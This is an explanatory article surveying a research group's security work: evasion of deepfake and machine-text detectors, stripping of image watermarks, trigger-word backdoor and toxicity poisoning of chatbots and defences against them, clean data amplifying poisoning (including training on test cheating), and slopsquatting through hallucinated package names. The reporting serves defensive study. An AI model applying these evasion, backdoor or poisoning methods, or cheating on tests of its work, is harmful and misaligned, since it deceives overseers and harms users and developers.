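GLTR-GPT2 had the best score in the laboratory and almost completely failed on two of the services. It counts how many of a text's words were among a language model's top predictions, and the result depends heavily on how the generator chose its words. The news detectors held up well, and two of them even improved. Their narrower subject is one likely reason. Another is that FAST and RoBERTa-Defense both use RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained language model than the BERT model behind BERT-Defense. (The group also rebuilt the detector from the 2017 review study with a newer kind of network, but it scored only 68% on articles from GROVER's generator.)

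As with video, training on a few relevant examples improved detection a lot. BERT-Defense's score on Reddit comments rose from 14.1% to 71.5% after further training on ten machine-written and ten human comments from the site, and to 95.2% with 100 of each.

The team then considered attackers who know how detectors work but cannot query the one they face. The simplest evasion was to change how randomly the generator picks its words, which the temperature setting also controlled in the fake-review study. This reduced the recall of the two GLTR detectors by 90.0% and 97.6% without lowering writing quality on an automatic measure. FAST's recall fell by at most 9.7%.

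In a second attack, the researchers replaced up to ten words in each article with less predictable synonyms, which reduced the articles' quality somewhat. Five of the detectors each missed between 23.2% and 91.3% of the altered articles, while BERT-Defense missed only about 1%. Retraining RoBERTa-Defense on 500 altered articles cut the attack's success rate from 51.4% to 1.6%, but the retraining protected only against that attack.

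Pu and colleagues thought a defence based on a text's meaning might last longer. FAST maps the people, places and things that an article mentions and how sentences refer back to them, because generators of the time often handled these inconsistently. To test whether this map made FAST resilient, the team removed most of its other parts. Against the most damaging change in word choice, the reduced version caught 80.1% of machine-written articles and the full version 81.6%, while RoBERTa-Defense, which has no such map, caught 71.5%. The map made much less difference on the commercial services' articles, where FAST led RoBERTa-Defense by less than three points.

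This advantage lasts only as long as generators make such mistakes, and generators have improved greatly since the team collected its articles in 2020 and 2021. In the 2025 study of product reviews mentioned earlier, general-purpose language models did no better than chance, though a detector trained for the task could do better.

### Customised image generators

Retraining on each new source becomes less practical as the number of sources grows. By 2024 internet users had published more than 3,000 customised versions of Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator. A technique called LoRA had reduced the computation needed for customisation by training only a small set of added weights. Abdullah, Cheruvu and colleagues (2024) studied how these customised models affected eight detectors in *An Analysis of Recent Advances in Deepfake Image Detection*.

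Abdullah and colleagues first tried to remove a flaw from earlier tests. If a dataset's real images are sharp photographs of cars and its fakes are blurry faces, a detector can score well without learning anything about authenticity. They therefore used a high-quality generator to make fakes from the captions of real images, and retrained every detector on the resulting dataset. One detector, UnivCLIP, uses features from CLIP, a foundation model (a large pretrained model adaptable to many tasks). These features separated real from fake images almost perfectly in UnivCLIP's original data, but not cleanly in the new dataset.

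The researchers then tested seven of the detectors on 16 customised versions of Stable Diffusion. (The eighth handles only faces.) They measured the proportion of its original recall that each detector lost:

ΔR = (R₁ − R₂) / R₁

R₁ is the share of fakes the detector caught from the generator it was trained on, and R₂ is the share it caught from a customised one. The average loss ranged from 19.69% to 53.92%. DCT, which looks for regular patterns in an image's frequencies, had the smallest loss. Combining it with UnivCLIP, so that an image was flagged if either detector flagged it, raised recall on the customised generators from 71.3% to 90.0% and lowered precision from 84.7% to 83.0%. Adding information from image noise, which NoiseScope also uses, helped DCT on fully retrained generators but barely helped on those customised with LoRA.

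The detectors did much worse when someone tried to evade them. In the team's attack, the attacker builds a stand-in detector from a public foundation model and adjusts an image generator until the stand-in classifies its faces as real. The changes appear in the image's content, as part of an edit such as a smile or lipstick, rather than as added noise. With the most effective of three foundation models, five of the eight detectors lost more than 70% of their recall, even though the team had trained all eight on images from the attacker's original generator.

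DCT did worst, losing 88.35%, because the adjusted generator no longer left the frequency patterns that DCT relied on. UnivCLIP lost only 12.47%. Good performance on unfamiliar generators therefore doesn't reliably predict good performance against an attacker.

Abdullah and colleagues found two partial remedies. The first was a new detector based on a foundation model with far more training data. It lost at most 0.41% of its recall, but a software incompatibility prevented the team from using the same foundation model as the attacker's stand-in, so an equally well-equipped attacker might have done better. The second was to train three detectors on examples of the attack. For one of them, Gram-Net, this cut the loss of recall from 47.20% to 3.43%, even after the attacker retrained the stand-in on the same examples. The researchers still described this as a temporary measure, since an attacker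 could adapt in other ways.

More recent detectors have better reported results on unfamiliar generators. *FakeScope* (2025) introduced a detector based on a large model that handles both images and text. In its developers' own tests on images from 17 generators, many of them new to it, the detector outperformed every rival. This is encouraging evidence that it can handle customised and newly released generators, but weaker evidence that it can withstand deliberate evasion, since DCT performed so differently in the two situations.

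### Protecting images in advance

If deepfakes can't be detected reliably, the owner of an image might instead protect it before anyone misuses it. Several schemes do this with a protective perturbation, a change usually too slight to notice. Depending on the scheme, the perturbation may disrupt face-editing software, stop a model from learning an artist's style, or act as a watermark that identifies the image later. Some companies could also watermark images as they generate them, which would make the images easier to recognise as synthetic.

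Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, found that widely available image-editing models can remove many of these perturbations when given a simple instruction to clean up the image. The models compress an image to its main visible features and then rebuild it, which often removes the faint perturbation. Earlier attacks had to be designed for each kind of protection, but this one used the same approach in all eight case studies, which covered six protection schemes.

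| Scheme | Purpose | Images on which it still worked |
|---|---|---|
| UnGANable | Prevent manipulation of faces | 22.2% |
| PRC | Watermark images during generation | 25.8% |
| VINE | Watermark existing images | 87.8% |
| SIREN | Reveal that a model was trained on an image | 1.6% |

Before the attack, each scheme worked on all the tested images. The figures are for the open model that best combined removing the protection with preserving the image, using whichever of eight instructions worked best. An attacker who could not compare instructions might do somewhat worse. Blurring, which needs no advanced AI, defeated UnGANable on 63% of images. VINE resisted the editing models because it hides its watermark in broad, gradual variations, but much of the watermark lay near the edges of the picture, so trimming less than 1% of the image left it detectable in only 6.6% of cases.

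The team also tested Mist, which is meant to stop models from imitating an artist. They trained an image generator on 19 Mist-protected Van Gogh paintings, with and without cleaning them first, and used a classifier to judge the style of its output. Van Gogh was among the classifier's top three guesses for 1.3% of images without cleaning and 74.6% with it, compared with 48.2% for INSIGHT, a specialised attack. Even after cleaning, Van Gogh was the top guess for only 4.1% of images, so the imitation was far from exact on this measure.

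Newer and larger models were generally better at removing protections, and Pleimling and colleagues expect the problem to grow as these models improve. They included the editing model in the protection process to design perturbations that would survive it, but the model could still remove them. They concluded that many current schemes give a false sense of security and that developers should test any new scheme against off-the-shelf models. They considered VINE's use of gradual variations promising if someone can fix its weakness at the edges. A better scheme cannot protect copies that other people have already saved, so the owner of an image has only one chance to protect it.

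## Poisoned training data and language-model security, 2023 to 2026

Some developers keep a chatbot up to date by periodically retraining it on its recent conversations. This costs less than collecting new dialogues, but it lets anyone who talks to the chatbot add to its training data. Microsoft's Tay learned this way, and the company soon had to remove it from Twitter after users fed it abuse. *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* (Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues, 2023, with Viswanath as last author) measured how well such data poisoning works when software agents talk to the chatbot.

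### Teaching a chatbot to be abusive

During retraining, the chatbot learns to imitate each user message as a reply to the three turns before it. Developers don't train it to imitate its own messages, since that would reinforce its mistakes. An attacker controls only the user's side of a conversation, which is the side the chatbot imitates.

In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker's agent sends toxic messages throughout a conversation, so the chatbot learns to answer all kinds of remarks with abuse. In a backdoor attack, the agent first sends a harmless message containing a trigger word, waits for the chatbot's reply and then sends a toxic message. The trigger is still among the last three turns at that point, so the chatbot learns to become abusive when the trigger appears. An attacker could choose a word that people use when expressing a certain political belief, and the chatbot would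 then bully only those people.

Testing this on people would have been unethical, so the researchers used other chatbots to simulate ordinary users. They generated 24,000 ten-turn conversations for each of two victim chatbots: DD-BART, a small model they had fine-tuned on everyday dialogues, and BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot trained on conversations chosen for qualities such as empathy. The most effective toxic messages generally came from a chatbot the team had trained on abusive Reddit comments, probably because its insults fitted the conversation better than insults drawn at random from a dataset.

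When the agent poisoned 30% of conversations, DD-BART gave toxic replies to 21.98% of harmless messages and 60.52% of toxic ones. BlenderBot's rates were 7.60% and 40.06%. When the agent poisoned 1% of conversations, harmless messages almost never received toxic replies, but DD-BART still gave toxic replies to up to 13.78% of toxic messages.

Backdoors were harder to plant in chatbots than in the text classifiers that T-Miner examined. With 10% of conversations poisoned, the trigger made DD-BART give toxic replies 74.82% of the time, while triggers in the classifiers worked over 99% of the time. BlenderBot's rate was 2.18% even with 30% poisoned. The team raised this to 99.50% by using toxic messages that repeated the same phrases, but a developer could spot such messages more easily.

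The researchers then tested existing defences, all of which rely on a classifier to detect toxic language. The table shows how often DD-BART gave toxic replies after an attack on 30% of conversations. In the "evasive" columns, the attacker replaced words with synonyms until a publicly available classifier stopped flagging the message.

| Defence | Toxic messages | Toxic messages, evasive | Trigger | Trigger, evasive |
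|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.52% | 56.80% | 89.62% | 61.56% |
| Filter the training data | 5.86% | 36.72% | 0.02% | 46.56% |
| Same, with Google's Perspective API | 10.86% | 31.00% | 0.72% | 38.70% |
| Filter training data and replies | 5.42% | 18.24% | 0.00% | 13.38% |
| Label toxic examples during training | 6.62% | 33.52% | 0.00% | 47.46% |

The results without evasion probably overstate how well the defences worked, because the team's own filter also judged whether replies were toxic and would have missed the same things in both roles. Perspective, which lacked this advantage, still reduced toxicity a lot. The attacker could evade the defender's classifier without access to it, but success varied. Against BlenderBot, only 16.5% of the altered backdoor messages got past the filter, and the trigger rarely worked. The study also left out detection of the fake accounts themselves, the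 subject of Viswanath's early research.

### Training safely with an imperfect filter

Attackers can always invent new kinds of abuse, so the group next looked for a defence that would work even when the filter missed much of it. *Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2025) describes this defence, which lets a developer fine-tune a trusted model on conversations from an untrusted source. Viswanath was again the last author, and the group presented the paper at the CODASPY conference in 2026.

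Optimus first looks for toxic examples by asking LLaMA-2-Chat, a Meta model trained to refuse harmful requests, whether continuing each conversation would be safe. If the model gives "no" a probability of at least 0.5, Optimus flags the conversation. This method needs no labelled examples and achieved an average F1 score of 90.3%, compared with 74.5% for OpenAI's moderation tool and 70% for Perspective.

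Optimus then replaces each flagged reply with "healing data", which is either a stock apology or a sympathetic reply that a safe model writes to fit the conversation. The developer fine-tunes the chatbot on the repaired dataset. In a last step, called direct preference optimisation, the chatbot learns to prefer each healing reply to the toxic one it replaced. For a conversation x, training maximises the average of

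log σ(β · log[π(y_heal | x) / π_ref(y_heal | x)] − β · log[π(y_toxic | x) / π_ref(y_toxic | x)])

π is the probability that the chatbot gives to a reply, π_ref is the probability it gave before this step, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula's value rises as the healing reply becomes more likely and the toxic reply less likely. The setting β controls how far the chatbot may move from its earlier behaviour.

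Filtering removes the toxic examples that the classifier finds, but the chatbot still learns from those it misses. This last step uses the examples the classifier found to teach a general preference, which may carry over to the ones it missed. The team tested this on a version of LLaMA-2-Chat fine-tuned on data that was 10% toxic. The toxic examples were subtle, such as replies that agreed with a hateful remark, expressed a prejudice or ignored signs that a user might self-harm. Without a defence, the model gave toxic replies to 59.6% of toxic prompts, compared with 13.1% after training on clean data. The table gives the rates with sympathetic healing replies.

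| Classifier | Filtering only | With healing data | Full Optimus |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-Chat | 44.1% | 7.6% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI moderation | 53.0% | 19.5% | 9.7% |
| Perspective | 51.7% | 16.9% | 7.7% |

Training took 2.49 hours instead of 1.22, not counting the time to write the healing data, and the chatbot became slightly worse at predicting real replies. On more openly offensive language, Optimus met its target with every combination of classifier and healing data except OpenAI's tool with sympathetic replies, which left 15.4% of responses toxic, compared with 8.8% after clean training.

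Cheruvu and colleagues also weakened the classifier so that it caught only 15% of one kind of toxic example. Overall toxicity stayed near or below the level after clean training when that kind was prejudice or ignored risks, but 46% of replies were toxic when it was agreement with toxic remarks, the most common kind. The paper's claim that Optimus tolerates such extreme bias is therefore too broad.

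Adaptive attackers had limited success. One attack added an optimised string to each toxic example, which cut the classifier's recall by 52.23 percentage points, but Optimus still kept toxicity to 7.9%. A more effective attack made the model that writes the healing replies produce toxic text in 10.54% of cases, which left the finished chatbot toxic 17.3% of the time, compared with 50.06% without a defence. The researchers also repeated the 2023 attacks that evade filters. The best earlier defence had allowed toxic replies to 15.56% of triggers and 18.08% of toxic messages, and Optimus reduced these to 0.04% and 0.64%.

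### When clean data strengthens the poison

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that contradict two assumptions. The two studies above assume that the harmful examples are themselves toxic, so a good enough classifier could find them. A developer might also expect added clean data to dilute any poison that remained.

The researchers told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered ordinary questions in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered 72.0% of questions from "Michael" in German and none from anyone else. Longer training on the poisoned lists did not have this effect, and twenty times as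 many poisoned lists produced at most 4.0% German answers. (A second model, Gemma, did learn German from poisoned lists alone in one run with 100,000 of them.)

According to Clarke and colleagues, the name Michael and the task of writing number lists always occur together in the poisoned data, so either could be the cue for German. The model mostly links German to the task, so it doesn't use German when Michael asks for a story. The clean lists show the same task without German, which makes the name a better predictor of German.

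The effect also occurred with harmful behaviour. The team fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating on tests of its work, each with an instruction that invited it to cheat. Training on this data alone left the model about as misaligned as before, with 6.7% of its answers misaligned under that instruction. The share rose to 15.7% when clean examples made up 80% of a dataset of the same size.

A chatbot that learns from its users is exposed to this problem because ordinary conversations supply the clean examples. Optimus, which Clarke and colleagues did not test, judges exchanges one at a time, and its toxicity classifier would not flag a list of numbers. Testing a suspicious dataset by training a model on that data alone could also make the dataset seem safe.

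### Software packages that do not exist

Language models can create a security hole even if nobody has tampered with them. Programmers often install packages, which are bundles of reusable code, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A code-writing model sometimes recommends a package that doesn't exist, an error called package hallucination.

An invented package name is at first only a nuisance, because the installation fails. But anyone can upload a package to these registries under an unused name. An attacker can ask popular models for code, note the false names they produce, and register a malicious package under one of them. If a model later gives a programmer the same name, the installation succeeds and the attacker's code runs on the programmer's computer. Checking that the package exists no longer helps, because the attacker has registered it. Security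 researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) measured the danger in *We Have a Package for You!*, which won a Distinguished Paper Award at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. Joseph Spracklen of the University of Texas at San Antonio led the work, and Viswanath was the fifth of six authors. The team had 16 models write 576,000 code samples, using questions from the programming site Stack Overflow and tasks based on descriptions of popular packages. They collected package names from installation commands and from the models' answers when asked what their code required, then compared these names with lists of real packages.

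Of 2.23 million recommendations, 19.7% were false, and these contained 205,474 different invented names. Commercial models averaged 5.2% false recommendations, and open models averaged 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

Attackers need false package names that models repeat. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced a false name and ran each ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name appeared all ten times, while in 39% it never returned. Of the false names, 81% were each produced by only one of the 16 models. Few were simple misspellings, as only 13.4% differed from a real package name by one or two characters. An attacker would therefore do better to query the models than to guess names.

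The team tested three remedies on two open models. Retrieval added information about relevant real packages to the prompt, self-checking asked the model whether its suggestions were valid, and fine-tuning retrained the model on answers with the names of nonexistent packages removed. The table shows the share of recommended packages that did not exist.

| Remedy | DeepSeek Coder | CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|
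| None | 16.14% | 26.28% |
| Retrieval | 12.24% | 13.40% |
| Self-checking | 13.04% | 25.51% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.66% | 10.27% |
| All three | 2.40% | 9.32% |

Fine-tuning worked best but made DeepSeek much worse at programming. The share of problems it solved on HumanEval, a standard test, fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, while CodeLlama's fell from 19.6% to 16.4%. Developers who cannot accept that loss could use retrieval instead. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that retrieval reduced the average package hallucination rate for Python from 24.7% to 11.5% across the models tested. These figures depend heavily on what counts as a false package, and the same study showed that including modules that come with Python would have raised the starting rate to 32.3%.

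### Newer models and real attacks

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five models released between October 2025 and March 2026 on the same prompts. Depending on the model, 3.63% to 5.02% of the packages mentioned did not exist. The rate for the only open model, DeepSeek V3.2, was 4.80%, so the large gap between open and commercial models had disappeared in this small group. The comparison with 2024 is inexact because Churilov took package names from the code and installation commands, while Spracklen's team also asked the models to list them. Small models that people run on their own computers may still do worse. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a checking tool flagged 21.7% of the packages such models recommended, but only half of the flagged names were missing from PyPI, and the rest existed but had suspicious descriptions.

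All five models that Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker could reach customers of several companies with one package. Few people seem to have exploited this so far. About 1% of the false names were registered within six months, and names on a list that Churilov had accidentally made public were registered no faster than the others. But at least 23 names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware, and someone registered another to host malware after the experiment.

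Daily Security Review's *PhantomRaven Campaign Exploits AI Package Suggestions to Get into Developer Systems* describes a larger attack, in which attackers uploaded 126 malicious packages to npm and people downloaded them more than 86,000 times. Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Malware Uses Invisible Dependencies to Infect Dozens of Packages* reports that the attackers chose package names to exploit language models' mistakes. Many of the packages also imitated real tools, so the download total doesn't show how many victims followed an AI's advice.

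In another case, the security company Aikido found that the name of a non-existent package, react-codeshift, had spread to 237 code repositories through instructions that an AI had apparently written for coding agents. An Aikido researcher registered the name before an attacker could. The package received a couple of downloads a day, which the company attributes to agents following the instructions. When an agent installs packages by itself, a person has no chance to notice a strange name first.

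### Generated data for security tools

Generative models can also help defenders, who often have too few examples of attacks to train a good classifier. In *Taming Data Challenges in ML-based Security Tasks Using Generative AI*, Kanchi, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025), with Viswanath as last author, tested six existing generators and a new one, Nimai, on seven tasks such as recognising malware. Nimai creates variations on a chosen real example, so a defender can add data where it is scarcest. Nimai improved performance by up to 32.6% on detecting hijacked internet routes, a task with about 180 training examples. It also helped a malware classifier recover after malware had changed, using as few as 64 newly labelled examples. But five of the six existing generators failed to train or produce data on at least one task, and one of them failed on six of the seven. Most generators, including Nimai,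 brought no improvement on three tasks whose data had wrong labels, overlapping classes or mostly empty values. A generator that learns from such data can reproduce its faults.

### Public statements on AI's risks

Viswanath says on his Virginia Tech page that his group's main mission is to ensure "the safety and trustworthiness of emerging AI technologies". He divides the work into defending people against attackers who use AI, securing AI systems, and using AI to build better defences.

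When Virginia Tech (2023) reported a $600,000 National Science Foundation award for his chatbot research with Daphne Yao, Viswanath told the university's news service that companies were deploying chatbots before anyone fully understood their weaknesses. He was especially worried about people using them for mental health support and about children talking to them. He also warned that chatbots with backdoors "may be benign until triggered."

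SoS-VO's *Computer Science Researchers Lead the Defense against the Dark Side of Tech*, a summary of another Virginia Tech article, reports Viswanath's view that with text generators, attackers no longer need to hire people or develop complex algorithms to spread false content. They can tell a model to write like a poet or like a member of a particular demographic group, which makes the text harder to recognise as artificial. According to the summary, even the most critical readers will probably be unable to tell the false content from the truth.

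In July 2023, according to Viswanath's page, an article by Neil Savage in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, featured his group's study of text detectors. In August, the Bipartisan Virginia Technology and Innovation Caucus, a group of state legislators, invited him to join an initiative on the opportunities and risks of using AI in government. He takes no position on AI regulation or longer-term risks on his page or in his 2023 comments on chatbots.
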